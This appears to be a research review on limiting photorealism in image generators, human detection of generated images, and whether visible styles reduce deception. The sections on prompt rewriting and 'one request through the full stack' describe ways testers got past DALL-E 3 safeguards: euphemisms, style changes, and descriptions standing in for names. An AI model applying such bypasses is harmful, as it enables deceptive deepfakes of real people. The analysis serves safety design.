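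Preference models can also penalise texture such as grain. Guo and colleagues compared deliberately grainy, blurred or badly exposed photographs with clean generated versions of the same scenes. Although the prompt had asked for the flaws, the preference model HPSv3, whose scores mostly run from 0 to 15, rated the clean versions 5.9 points higher on average. *RealGen* (2025) reports that two other preference models favour particular colours, red tones for HPSv2 and purple ones for PickScore.

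Centred subjects may have a simpler cause. Lee argues that big companies want reliable pictures, and the most reliable way to draw a person is to put an average-looking one in the middle of the frame. A generator can also pick up a look from other generators' images in its training data. Lee and colleagues found that even a small proportion of these images biased their model's output, so they tried to remove them all.

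Developers treat the "AI look" as a defect. *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes a reward that checks skin for pores and small differences in tone and marks down a plastic or waxy appearance. *PortraitGen* (2026) penalises oily skin. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* advertises a model that overcomes the "oversaturated 'AI look'".

To give a generator a deliberate look, its maker would choose a visual feature that appears in landscapes as well as faces, and test that every new version keeps it. The training could be almost the same as training for realism. RealGen uses software that detects AI images to steer its generator away from telltale signs, and a maker could reverse that reward to make the signs stronger. But detectors also respond to patterns that people can't see, so unless human viewers helped to set the reward, the result might be closer to a hidden watermark than to a visible style.

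### Style presets and adapters

A preset fixes the look before the user types anything. Each style on a menu like Image Playground's can add a set phrase to the prompt or load an adapter. An adapter changes a layer's weights from W to W + kBA, where BA is the learned change and k is the strength of the style. Setting k to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 applies the full style.

Krea's style-reference system gives users similar control. They supply pictures in the style they want and set how strongly each one counts. A developer that wanted its generator to make only drawings could choose the pictures itself and fix their strength. But style is hard to separate from subject. Lee and colleagues say that objects from the reference picture often appeared in the new one, so a style learned from cartoon alligators might add alligators to other scenes.

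A style preset doesn't change the underlying model, which can still make photographic pictures. A menu of presets limits realism only if users can't use the model any other way and the chosen style is strong enough to override their prompts. For example, if someone selects "Sketch" and types "35mm photograph of my boss", the prompt conflicts with the preset.

### Prompt rewriting

A company can also rewrite a user's prompt before the image model receives it. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* published what appeared to be ChatGPT's instructions for this step, which OpenAI had not confirmed. Every rewritten prompt had to begin with a type of image, such as a photo or a watercolour, and at least one or two of every four pictures had to be photos unless the request suggested otherwise. These rules would have made photographs more common. A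 company could reverse that default by changing one sentence, without retraining the model.

The instructions also required ChatGPT to replace names and revealing titles, so that a president became a "politician" and the Pope a "religious figure". Changing the prompt doesn't remove the image model's learned associations. In one of OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT replaced Kim Jong-un's name with "a political leader" in a request for an image of him playing a ukulele on a beach in Hawaii. The early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes still drew the public figure.

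Users can often find words that a rewriter doesn't recognise. OpenAI's testers asked for "red liquid" when they wanted blood. They also found that DALL·E 3 often refused requests for misleading photorealistic pictures or made unconvincing ones, but that changing the style could get round this. Their example was a grainy CCTV image of a handcuffed man leaving a burning building. A rewriter that only deletes the word "photo" would miss that request.

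Adding a drawn style to every prompt would be safer, and a uniform style may be easy to achieve. Lee and colleagues found that their prompt-rewriting model tended to settle on a single safe style unless they kept rewarding it for variety. Users of a hosted service can't skip the rewriting, so it limits how realistic an image the model can be asked for, though the model may still produce a more realistic one.

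### Steering during sampling

DALL·E 3 had one limit that acted during image generation. If a classifier classified a finished image as racy, the system resubmitted the prompt with a special flag, and the classifier then steered the second attempt away from such content. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) explains this method, called classifier guidance.

At each step, the generator predicts the noise in the unfinished picture. A separate classifier, trained on noisy images, estimates the probability that the picture belongs to some class y. The software works out which small changes to the picture would raise that probability and adjusts the noise prediction to match:

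ε̂ = ε_θ(xₜ, t, c) − s √(1 − ᾱₜ) ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

Here ε̂ is the adjusted prediction, p(y | xₜ) is the classifier's estimate, and ∇ gives the direction of change that raises the logarithm of that estimate fastest. The term √(1 − ᾱₜ) is the amount of noise at step t, and s sets how strongly the classifier changes the prediction. To limit photorealism, a maker would train the classifier to recognise photographs and set y to "not a photograph".

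The scale s acts roughly as an exponent on the classifier's probability. Suppose the classifier gives one possible picture a 0.9 probability of not being a photograph and another 0.6. At s = 1, guidance favours the first by 1.5 to 1, and at s = 10 by about 58 to 1. A higher s also reduces variety. In one of Dhariwal and Nichol's tests, raising s from 1 to 10 increased precision, a measure of how realistic the individual pictures are, from 0.56 to 0.76. Recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the model covers, fell from 0.65 to 0.44.

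Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, showed how to get a similar effect without a classifier. The model predicts the noise twice, once with the caption and once with a blank one, and the software exaggerates the difference. A generator's maker could replace the blank caption with "photograph" to push the picture away from photographs. Generators routinely use classifier-free guidance to follow prompts more closely. At high settings it also produces harsh contrast and saturated colours, so it probably contributed to the accidental AI look.

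Guidance leaves the model's weights unchanged and only makes some pictures more likely than others. Even if a company applies it to every request, it sets a strong default but doesn't rule out photorealistic pictures. It also steers by the classifier's estimate, which may not match what a viewer sees. For example, a faint canvas texture might be enough to change the estimate without anyone noticing it on a phone. Because the formula adjusts a noise prediction, it doesn't carry over directly to autoregressive generators such as GPT-4o's.

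### Output classifiers

The last check examines the finished picture. To enforce a limit on realism in pictures of real people, it has to detect both a photographic look and a recognisable face. If each test independently caught 95% of cases, together they would catch about 90%. OpenAI added a filter for public figures to DALL·E 3 after the early version sometimes generated them when the prompt hadn't asked for them.

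OpenAI's work on its racy-image classifier shows how hard such a filter is to build. The company first labelled training images by their prompts, but unsafe prompts often produced safe pictures. The classifier also missed small offensive areas in otherwise harmless images, so OpenAI trained it on harmless images with a racy picture pasted over a fifth of each one. With this and other improvements, detection on 64 difficult images rose from 1.6% to 78.1%. On a separate test set, the finished classifier still flagged about 10% of harmless pictures. A filter for photorealism would have the same difficulty with small areas, such as a photographic face on a television in a cartoon living room.

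An output classifier limits how realistic an image users of a hosted service can get, except when it makes a mistake, without changing the model. Companies can apply a similar check to uploads. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2, it restricted uploaded images that showed a photorealistic person, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*.

### One request through the full stack

On a service that uses all these limits and allows political satire, a user might name a prime minister and ask for "a photo" of him leaving a burning building in handcuffs.

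1. A text check looks for forbidden requests and lets this one through as satire.
2. The rewriter changes the name to "a politician" and "photo" to "ink drawing".
3. The preset loads an ink-drawing adapter at full strength.
4. The image model starts work. Its training data contained almost no photographs, its captions never linked the minister's name to his face, and its preference training favoured drawings.
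5. At each step, guidance pushes the picture further from a photograph.
6. The output classifier finds neither a photographic look nor a recognisable face, and the user receives a drawing of an unknown politician.

The user tries again with "a grainy security-camera still" and describes the minister's white hair and round glasses. The prompt contains neither a name nor the word "photo", so the rewriter doesn't change it. The adapter, the training and the guidance still apply, and the result is probably a smudgy grey drawing.

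Without those three layers, the model could produce a convincing still, and only the output classifier could stop it. The grain might hide the face from the classifier but leave it recognizable to people who know the minister. Real services are closer to this reduced version. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes much the same three checks as the system card for version 2.5. OpenAI acknowledged in the later card that "heightened realism" could make deepfakes more convincing, but it relied on those checks rather than a less realistic look.

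If the imaginary service published its weights, only the training would still limit the picture, until someone fine-tuned the model on photographs.

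## How well do people tell generated images from photographs?

When people know that some pictures are generated, they correctly identify about 50% to 85% of the generated ones, depending on how the researchers chose the pictures and who is looking. They also mistake 14% to 44% of real photographs for generated images. This error gets less attention, but it matters a great deal outside the laboratory, where most pictures are real.

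### Hits, false alarms and bias

The largest experiment is by Kamali and colleagues. In its main phase, from February to June 2024, 37,568 visitors to a public website judged 149 photographs and 450 images from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe's Firefly. They correctly identified 76% of the generated images and 74% of the photographs.

In the terms of the d′ formula, the hit rate H was 0.76 and the false-alarm rate F was 0.26. On the normal curve, z(0.76) is about 0.71 and z(0.26) is about −0.64, so:

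d′ = 0.71 − (−0.64) = 1.35

A viewer who doesn't lean towards either answer gets about 69% right at a d′ of 1, 84% at a d′ of 2 and 93% at a d′ of 3.

The leaning has its own measure, the criterion c:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A viewer with a positive c leans towards answering "real", and one with a negative c leans towards "generated". The Kamali figures give a c of about −0.03, which is almost neutral.

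Two viewers with the same accuracy can differ a lot on these measures. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, compared people with AI models on the same portraits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 generated portraits but also labelled 22.7% of the photographs as generated. Its overall accuracy was 88.6%, almost the same as the 88.5% for people in their twenties, but its d′ was 3.41 and theirs was 2.33. The model was much better at telling the two kinds of picture apart, but it was no more accurate overall because it answered "generated" too readily (its c was −0.97, while theirs was close to zero).

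Perfect scores need a small correction because z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tests whether people can recognise AI teammates, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials. With this correction, someone who identifies all ten generated images has a hit rate of 10.5/11, or about 95%.

### Which images fooled people in 2024

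The Kamali team's 76% is an average, and accuracy varied widely between images. Visitors recognised the easiest generated image 99% of the time and the hardest 32%. Accuracy on photographs ranged from 28% to 92%.

The team also picked the 450 images from more than 3,000 for their realism, and left out of its averages the 72 images that people identified correctly more than 90% of the time, 68 of which were generated. Typical output from the same generators was therefore probably easier to recognise than the images behind the 76% figure.

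All the generated images showed people. Accuracy was 72.7% for generated portraits, 77.2% for full-length figures, 76.2% for posed groups and 73.4% for candid groups. Kamali and colleagues conclude that complex scenes are easier to judge because they give the generator more chances to make a mistake. That explains why portraits, with their simple poses and blurred backgrounds, are hard, but not why candid groups, the most complex scenes, were nearly as hard.

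Viewers' accuracy on the portraits was 76% for Midjourney, 74% for Stable Diffusion and 73% for Firefly. Whatever remained of Midjourney's look after the researchers' prompting and selection raised accuracy by only two or three percentage points.

To measure the effect of hand-picking, the team took 39 of its chosen images and generated at least 11 more from each prompt. On average, the chosen images were harder to recognise as generated than the new ones, by 16.9 points for Stable Diffusion, 19.0 for Firefly and only 7.8 for Midjourney. Midjourney's difference may be smaller because its outputs all share a look that choosing between them can't remove, but the experiment didn't test this.

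Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz aimed for a more ordinary mix of easy and difficult images, and players got 62% right. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 answers from 12,500 people who played in the first week of August 2024. Each game showed 15 pictures, drawn from about 350 photographs and more than 700 images from generators including DALL·E 3, Midjourney version 6, two versions of Stable Diffusion and Amazon's Titan.

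Players did worse on this mix than visitors did on the Kamali team's hand-picked images, probably in part because the subjects differed. Players were best at judging pictures of people and worst at natural and urban landscapes, which the Kamali set didn't include. The quiz also contained real photographs in which Stable Diffusion had replaced one object. Players got fewer than half of these right, which isn't surprising because most of the pixels came from a camera.

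When participants in the Kamali experiment explained their answers, 61% of comments mentioned anatomy and 30% mentioned style, such as waxy skin or cinematic lighting. Participants in *Human vs. AI* (2024) often gave their "general impression" as the main reason, rather than a specific mistake. Those with more experience of generated images tended to be better at detecting them.

### Two portrait experiments, 31 points apart

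In two web experiments in late 2025, people judged whether pictures of ordinary men and women were photographs or generated images. Participants got 54% right in one experiment and 85% in the other.

The lower figure comes from Pavão, who used the captions of 60 real photographs as prompts for Midjourney version 7. Pavão ran each prompt several times with Midjourney's styling turned down and kept the most realistic result. Over 233 sessions of 20 pictures each, 165 users correctly identified 52% of the generated images and 56% of the photographs. Most of the users came through personal and professional networks, so they probably knew more about AI than the general public does.

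The higher figure comes from *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, a study of 1,664 people conducted between August 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave 70 photographs of faces to ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Each generator wrote a prompt to recreate each photograph, then made a portrait from that prompt. Participants practised on four pictures with the answers shown, then judged ten photographs and ten generated portraits. Half of the participants got at least 90% right.

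Hand-picking probably explains some of the gap, but going by the Kamali results, it would account for only about 8 to 19 of the 31 points. Midjourney may also have been more convincing than the other two generators, and the practice round may have helped. The generator did matter in the second experiment, where people using phones caught 88% of the Imagen portraits and 80% of the ChatGPT ones. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

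### Age, screens and confidence

The 85% average also depends on the participants' ages. Kim and colleagues, two of whom had run the portrait experiment, used the public data to break down its results by age. Accuracy was 88.5% for people in their twenties, 87.7% in their thirties, 80.5% in their forties, 71.8% in their fifties and 65.9% in their sixties. Nearly four-fifths of participants were under 40, so the average would fall to about 79% if each age group counted equally.

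Older people had a lower d′ (ability to tell the two apart), but their criterion (bias towards one answer) stayed close to zero, so generated images and photographs looked more alike to them. Telling them to be more suspicious would make them reject more photographs as well as more generated images.

Accuracy fell faster with age among phone users (about 0.6 points per year) than among computer users (0.2 points). Over 40 years, that comes to roughly 24 points on a phone and 9 on a computer. Few older people used a computer, and participants chose their own devices, so screen size may not be the cause. It is still a plausible cause, and *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, which tested faces that people already knew, barred phones so that participants could inspect the pictures properly.

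Among phone users, women in their fifties scored about 8 points lower than men of the same age, and women in their sixties 16 points lower. This gap did not appear at younger ages or among computer users. Confidence accounted for part of the gap, because it fell more steeply with age among women than among men.

People who said they were good at spotting AI images tended to be better at it. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.41 with confidence on phones, compared with 0.25 with how often people encountered AI. Liking or disliking AI images made no difference to accuracy.

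Participants also reported which clues they had used. The original analysis linked two clues, the picture's texture and a "painting-like" appearance, to higher accuracy on phones. The recalculation covered all devices and left out some faulty checklist answers. Among the visual clues, only texture was still clearly linked to higher accuracy. This slightly weakens the case for expecting people to recognise generated images by a painterly look, although neither generator was meant to produce one.

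### The generators of late 2025

The most worrying results come from pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and crumpled receipts. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes. GPT-4o described each one and wrote a prompt for recreating it, including flaws such as poor lighting. Six generators then each made one image from each prompt, and the researchers used all 1,200 images.

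136 adults judged 20 pictures each, half of them generated, and got 64.8% right. They caught the following shares of each generator's images:

| Generator | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus (Alibaba) | 93.0% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 (Tencent) | 83.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image (Google) | 62.4% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 52.5% |
| Flux-2-Max (Black Forest Labs) | 51.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image (Google) | 48.5% |

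In the study by Tan and colleagues, participants called 48.5% of the Gemini-3-Pro images synthetic but only 35.8% of the photographs, so they could still tell the two apart a little. The d′ for that generator is about 0.3, which is above zero but well below the 1.35 of the Kamali experiment. Tan and colleagues describe the results for the last two generators as indistinguishable from chance, which slightly understates how well participants did.

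The exact figure matters less than the fact that nobody hand-picked the images. In 2024, Kamali and colleagues thought that needing a person to choose the best images limited anyone producing fakes in bulk. By the end of 2025, the best generators could fool about half of viewers with the first picture they made. Images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, which Google also calls Nano Banana Pro, were the hardest to recognise as generated.

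Recent generators weren't always realistic, though. People identified almost all of Qwen's images as generated, even though the researchers had set it to a photographic style. The figure for Hunyuan may be too high, because the researchers cropped the bottom of its images, but not the others', to hide a watermark. The results also may not apply elsewhere, since participants wrote 98% of their explanations in Chinese and people in other places may know different generators.

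None of these experiments tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 or Apple's photorealistic Image Playground, both from later in 2026. For video, *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) reports 62% accuracy and an average d′ of 0.66, which is close to Tan's result for still images.

### Mistaking photographs for fakes

Only three of the more than 1,000 pictures in the Microsoft quiz fooled players more than 80% of the time, and all three were real photographs. The hardest showed American troops in Afghanistan under strange light, with helicopter blades frozen by a fast shutter. Players called it real only 12.6% of the time.

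People make the same mistake with ordinary pictures. Tan's participants rejected 51.3% of real receipts, often because of creases, warped paper or uneven text. They looked closely and noticed real details, but mistook the normal imperfections of thermal paper for signs of AI. They were more trusting of pictures of broken electronics, rejecting 31% of the photographs and missing 43% of the fakes.

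People were mistaking real photographs for generated images before the newest generators appeared. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), they misjudged a third of the real photographs. A limit on photorealism is supposed to protect trust in photographs, so these errors matter when assessing how well people cope without one.

The table compares the main experiments. Its d′ values are calculated from each experiment's overall rates, so they differ slightly from an average of individual scores.

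| Experiment | Pictures | Generated images caught | Photographs called generated | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing is not always believing* | Various subjects, 2023 | 56% | 33% | 0.6 |
| Kamali and colleagues | People, hand-picked, 2024 | 76% | 26% | 1.35 |
| Roca and colleagues | Various subjects, easy and hard, 2024 | 63% | about 40% | 0.6 |
| Pavão | People, hand-picked, 2025 | 52% | 44% | 0.2 |
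| Kim and colleagues (recalculation) | Portraits, 2025 | 85% | 14% | 2.1 |
| Tan and colleagues | Objects and scenes, not hand-picked, late 2025 | 65% | 36% | 0.8 |

People's accuracy at telling generated images from photographs has not declined steadily over time. Generators improved between 2023 and 2025, but the sets of pictures used to test people differ enough to hide the trend.

### What the combined results say

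Two reviews have combined many such experiments. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) covered 56 papers on images, video, audio and text, with 86,155 participants. Its preprint, *As good as chance*, gives an average accuracy of 53% for images (95% confidence interval 42% to 65%). *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) covered only still pictures of faces and found 56% accuracy across 36 studies and 13,197 participants.

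The first team concluded that people perform at chance level, and the second concluded that they do better. The two averages are only three points apart, so the disagreement is mostly about how certain each team could be. Stockner and colleagues also found large differences between studies, so any average is a poor guide to how well people recognize images from a particular generator.

Both reviews also cover an older technology, the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other, one to make images and the other to tell them from real ones. GANs could generate very good faces long before diffusion models could produce a convincing scene. In the Microsoft quiz, GAN faces still fooled more than half of players in 2024, and Roca and colleagues noted that these faces look like amateur snapshots.

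People could do worse than guessing on GAN faces. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed people real faces and faces from StyleGAN3, a late GAN. Untrained volunteers recruited online caught only 31% of the generated faces, and their average d′ was −0.49. A negative d′ means they saw some difference between the two sets but drew the wrong conclusion from it. One explanation is that GANs produce unusually average faces, which seem familiar and therefore real.

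### How much training helps

Gray and colleagues also tried a five-minute lesson. It covered mistakes such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, then gave ten practice faces with feedback. A new group of online volunteers who took the lesson caught 51% of the generated faces, 20 points more than the untrained group. But their d′ was −0.07, so they still did no better than chance. Part of the increase occurred because trained volunteers were no longer biased towards answering "real".

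The lesson was more useful for "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional memory for faces. Their d′ was 0.02 without training and 0.74 with it.

Among the 184 participants in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, those who had a short lesson scored 2.8 points higher than those who hadn't. They got better at recognising generated faces but worse at recognising real ones, which again suggests that the lesson partly made them more suspicious.

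The best result comes from *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, in which the analysts' d′ rose by 0.36 with no significant change in bias. That gain would take an unbiased viewer who started at the Kamali average from 75% to about 80% correct. The training included real photographs with compression and focus problems to teach the analysts that a flaw doesn't prove a picture is fake.

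### Looking for longer

People tell generated images from photographs more accurately when they have longer to look. The Kamali team varied the viewing time at random after each visitor's first five images. With one second, visitors correctly identified about 72% of the generated images and the same share of the photographs. With 20 seconds, they correctly identified about 82% of the generated images, but accuracy on photographs levelled off at about 77% after five seconds. Sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.2 at one second to about 1.65 at 20 seconds.

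The extra time helped viewers most in noticing objects that couldn't work, such as a tennis racket with slack strings. Among the more difficult images, accuracy on those with such faults was 18 points higher with unlimited time than with one second. For images with stylistic faults it was 11 points higher, partly because viewers had already noticed more of these faults in the first second. This suggests that a visible style would warn people who are scrolling better than small errors would.

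Other experiments seem to disagree about how time affects accuracy. Pavão found that slower answers were more accurate, while Tan and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 72% for the fastest fifth of answers to 61% for the slowest fifth. But in both experiments people chose how long to look, and they probably spent longer on pictures they found difficult. The Kamali result is better evidence because the researchers set the viewing time.

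### From a quiz to a feed

Most of these experiments showed about as many generated images as photographs, and about two-thirds of the pictures that players saw in the Microsoft quiz were generated. Someone scrolling through a feed may see far fewer. Suppose that 5% of the pictures in a feed are generated and that a viewer performs at the Kamali average. Out of 1,000 pictures:

- 50 are generated, and the viewer flags 76% of them, which is 38.
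- 950 are photographs, and the viewer flags 26% of them, which is 247.

The viewer has flagged 285 pictures, and only 38 of them, or 13%, are generated. In general, if p is the proportion of generated images, the share of flags that are correct is:

pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

When half the images are generated (p = 50%), as in a typical experiment, the same viewer's flags are right 75% of the time. The flags are less reliable when p is lower because there are many more photographs to flag by mistake, even though the viewer is just as perceptive.

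If 5% of pictures were generated, better viewers would still be wrong about most of the pictures they flagged. 24% of flags would be correct at the rates from the portrait experiment, and 9% at the rates from Tan's experiment. Claude Fable 5 caught every generated portrait, but it mistook so many photographs for generated images that only about 19% of its flags would be correct.

If a more cautious viewer with the same d′ of 1.35 flagged only 4% of photographs, about 31% of their flags would be correct, but they would catch just 34% of the generated images. To keep the hit rate at 76% and have half of the flags correct, the viewer would need a d′ of about 2.5, slightly more than people in their twenties managed with portraits. A limit on realism could raise d′ by making generated images look less like photographs, whereas a general warning may only shift the viewer's bias.

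These calculations also assume that the viewer is checking every picture. Participants in the experiments were asked to do this, but someone looking at a friend's post usually has no reason to. Pavão expected accuracy to be even lower at scrolling speed. The captions, account names and comments on real posts might expose a fake, but they can also make it more believable. The experiments left out all of this context. They measure how well people can identify generated images when asked to, but not how often people would question an image unprompted.

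## Does a recognisable style stop people from being deceived?

A recognisable style probably reduces deception, but by less than you would expect from the number of people who recognise it. In the most similar experiments, pictures and videos that people had good reason to think were fake still shifted their beliefs about 40% to 70% as much as convincing ones did. No experiment seems to have varied a generator's stylistic signature and then measured belief or sharing. The evidence comes from unintended styles, drawings, clumsily edited photographs and deepfake videos with warnings.

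### Noticing the style

Kamali and colleagues labelled the flaws in 218 generated images that viewers had identified as generated less than 80% of the time. Of these, 39% had a stylistic flaw, such as waxy skin or cinematic lighting. Viewers identified images with a stylistic flaw 64.9% of the time, compared with 65.0% for images with an anatomical flaw and 64.1% for images containing an object that couldn't work.

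An accidental style was therefore no better a warning than a badly drawn hand. But this comparison leaves out the easiest images, including any with an overwhelming style. The strength of a style seems to matter, although the evidence for this is only two pictures. Viewers identified a portrait with slightly wispy hair and an odd collar 47% of the time, and an image with an obviously cinematic look 73% of the time.

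After one second, viewers identified images with stylistic flaws only slightly more often (60%) than those with anatomical flaws (59%) or impossible objects (55%).

People who notice a style may still be unsure what it means. One of the Kamali team's participants noticed the lighting in a picture but could think of two explanations for it, writing that if the picture wasn't AI, it was "a staged photograph like a movie set".

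Bünzli and Eppler (2026) provide a better test of whether people draw the right conclusion in *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*. They studied whether generated pictures of floods, wildfires and hurricanes make Americans more willing to accept personal sacrifices for the climate. Their most realistic pictures, made with Midjourney, were close to photographs but had the dramatic lighting typical of generated images at the time.

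In the third experiment, about a third of the 1,494 participants saw one of these pictures without a label and said whether they thought it was a photograph, AI-generated or impossible to tell. Of these, 148 took it for a photograph, or about three in ten if the groups were similar in size. The rest include people who were unsure, and the question itself may have made some of them suspicious. But nobody had designed this look as a warning or taught people to recognise it, so a deliberately recognisable style could deceive fewer people.

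Bünzli and Eppler used ChatGPT to make the simplified pictures in their first two experiments because Midjourney tended to produce realistic images even when they asked for something else. In 2022, Midjourney's default style had been artistic.

People notice a drawn style, such as the ones Apple offered until 2026, almost automatically. Whether the style prevents deception therefore depends almost entirely on what they believe after noticing it.

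### Pictures that prove nothing

Pictures can make a claim seem true without providing any evidence for it. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an experiment in which Newman and colleagues showed people trivia statements, some with a photograph of the subject. One statement was that macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches. People judged the statements with photographs true more often, even though a photograph of macadamia nuts doesn't show what they are related to. Psychologists call this the truthiness effect.

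The effect appears with more than one set of statements. *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites a later experiment by Newman's group with a test statistic of F(1, 313) = 29.15. This converts to a partial η² of 29.15 / (29.15 + 313), so the photographs accounted for roughly 8.5% of the variation in ratings that other factors didn't explain. The same paper cites Tseng and Yuan (2023), who found that people thought fake science news was more credible as an image containing text than as plain text. Vlasceanu, Goebel and Coman (2020) found that emotional images made statements more believable than neutral images or no images did, and they replicated this in a second experiment.

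One explanation is that a picture makes the subject easier to imagine, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. If so, a clear drawing should have much the same effect as a photograph. Short verbal descriptions raised belief about as much as photographs in some of the early truthiness experiments, which supports this explanation. But another early finding about pictures, that images of brains make scientific arguments more convincing, largely disappeared in a large replication.

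People tend to believe a false headline more when the generated picture beside it looks more realistic. Realism itself may contribute to this effect, but pictures that differ in realism often differ in other ways too. No published experiment appears to have tested this by showing people the same false claim with a photographic image, with an illustration and with no image.

Bünzli and Eppler's first two experiments had three conditions suited to this question, but measured persuasion instead of false belief. Participants read a call for climate action with no picture, a schematic picture of a disaster or a near-photographic one. The table shows how many points each picture added to fear, sadness, guilt and despair on a seven-point scale, compared with the text alone.

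| Experiment | Schematic picture | Near-photographic picture |
|---|---|---|
| First (534 people) | 0.69 | 1.05 |
| Second (552 people) | 0.38 | 0.93 |

The schematic pictures had about two-thirds of the emotional effect of the realistic ones in the first experiment and two-fifths in the second, but they were no less persuasive. In the first experiment, average willingness to make sacrifices was 4.2 with text alone, 4.6 with a schematic picture and 4.5 with a realistic one. In the second, the pictures made no significant difference to willingness. One reason the realistic pictures weren't more persuasive is that they also made people feel more pressured, which worked against the emotional effect.

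A drawn style may therefore weaken a picture's emotional effect without making its message less persuasive. But the schematic pictures had less detail and depth as well as a different style, and nobody was trying to convince participants of something false.

### Deception without a photographic look

Some images can deceive without looking like photographs of an event. *SynCred-Bench* (2026) is a collection of generated images in credible-looking formats, each with a false claim written in it. The claims concern subjects such as education, healthcare, finance and public administration. The researchers made the images with OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and gave them signs of having circulated, such as marks from scanning, cropping or compression.

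A limit on photorealism could easily miss a fake letter from a school, since a letter isn't supposed to look like a photograph. A signature on every output could expose the fake, but only if the signature shows up on a plain white page and survives a bad scan.

Many other misleading images don't involve a generator, so a recognisable style in generated pictures would not help people spot them. *Beyond (Mis)Representation*, a study of COVID-19 misinformation, found that 52% of the items used visuals as evidence for their claims. In 35% of all items, the visual was genuine but misidentified, such as a real photograph with a false description. Only about 10% used manipulated visuals, all made with fairly simple editing. Generators have since made fabrication much easier, so the proportions may have changed.

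### When the fake is obvious

The closest test of whether looking fake stops an image from changing people's beliefs used edited photographs. In *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, Nash showed British adults a picture of a well-known event and then asked what had happened there. The first experiment used the 2012 Olympic torch relay, and the other two used the 2011 royal wedding.

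Some participants saw a genuine photograph, others saw a version to which a graphic artist had skilfully added protesters and police, and a third group saw an obvious fake. For the torch relay, the obvious fake was the skilful edit with a note saying that someone had "Photoshopped" it. For the wedding, it was a deliberately clumsy edit, in which some objects were the wrong size or colour and a police motorcycle had no front wheel. Separate volunteers rated how convincing the edits were on a scale up to 7. The two versions of the clumsy edit scored 2.6 and 2.1, while the skilful edit scored 4.6 and 5.9.

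Participants then estimated how many of every thousand spectators had come to protest. These are the median answers:

| Experiment | Genuine photograph | Skilful fake | Obvious fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torch relay, written note | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Royal wedding, clumsy edit | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| Royal wedding, clumsier edit | 10 | 20 | 10 |

In the last row, the obvious fake and the genuine photograph have the same median, but people who saw the fake still gave significantly higher estimates overall. Nash combined the experiments and expressed the effects in standard deviations (Cohen's d). The skilful fakes raised estimates by 0.70 and the obvious ones by 0.50, which is about 29% less. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0 to 0.40, so the true reduction could be anything from nothing to more than half.

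The written note accounts for part of that reduction. With the clumsy edits alone, which are more like a visible style than the note is, the effect fell from 0.70 to 0.67 in one experiment and from 0.60 to 0.38 in the other.

Nash suggests that the pictures made protest feel familiar or reminded people of unrest they had seen elsewhere. Either effect could occur without anyone trusting the pictures. The press had also speculated about protests before both events, so the idea was already plausible.

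The experiments probably exaggerate how much influence a picture with a signature would have. Viewers of a clumsily edited real photograph have to guess which parts are false, and could reasonably conclude that the protesters were badly pasted in but that some protest took place. With a signature over the whole image, they would know that no part of it came from a camera. Participants also read in a caption that the picture showed the event. But they answered within minutes, and over several weeks people might remember the protesters and forget the missing wheel.

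### Influence after a warning

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested how people respond to a video they have been told is fake. In the first two experiments, people watched a 60-second clip in which a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. Some first read a warning that the clip was a deepfake. A control group watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine covered the confession.

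Participants rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". In the second experiment, the average rating was −0.29 in the control group, 2.14 after the deepfake alone and 0.62 after the deepfake with a warning. The deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without the warning and by 0.91 with it, so the warning removed about 63% of its influence. The remaining difference between the warned group and the control group had a d of 0.60, compared with 0.96 in the first experiment.

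Some warned participants may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky separately analysed those who said the video was fake. In the first experiment, their average guilt rating was still 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group (d = 0.97), and 54% cited the video's content as a reason for thinking the official guilty. In the second, the difference was smaller (d = 0.44). A third experiment, about a vegan influencer who appeared to confess to eating meat, had no control group of this kind, but half of the warned participants who recognised the video as fake still relied on its content.

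It is hard to tell how much of this would happen outside an experiment. Participants were judging a fictional official from a fake video in a made-up story. Some may have answered the way film viewers think of a character as guilty while knowing that an actor is playing the part. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, although nothing in the written explanations suggested it.

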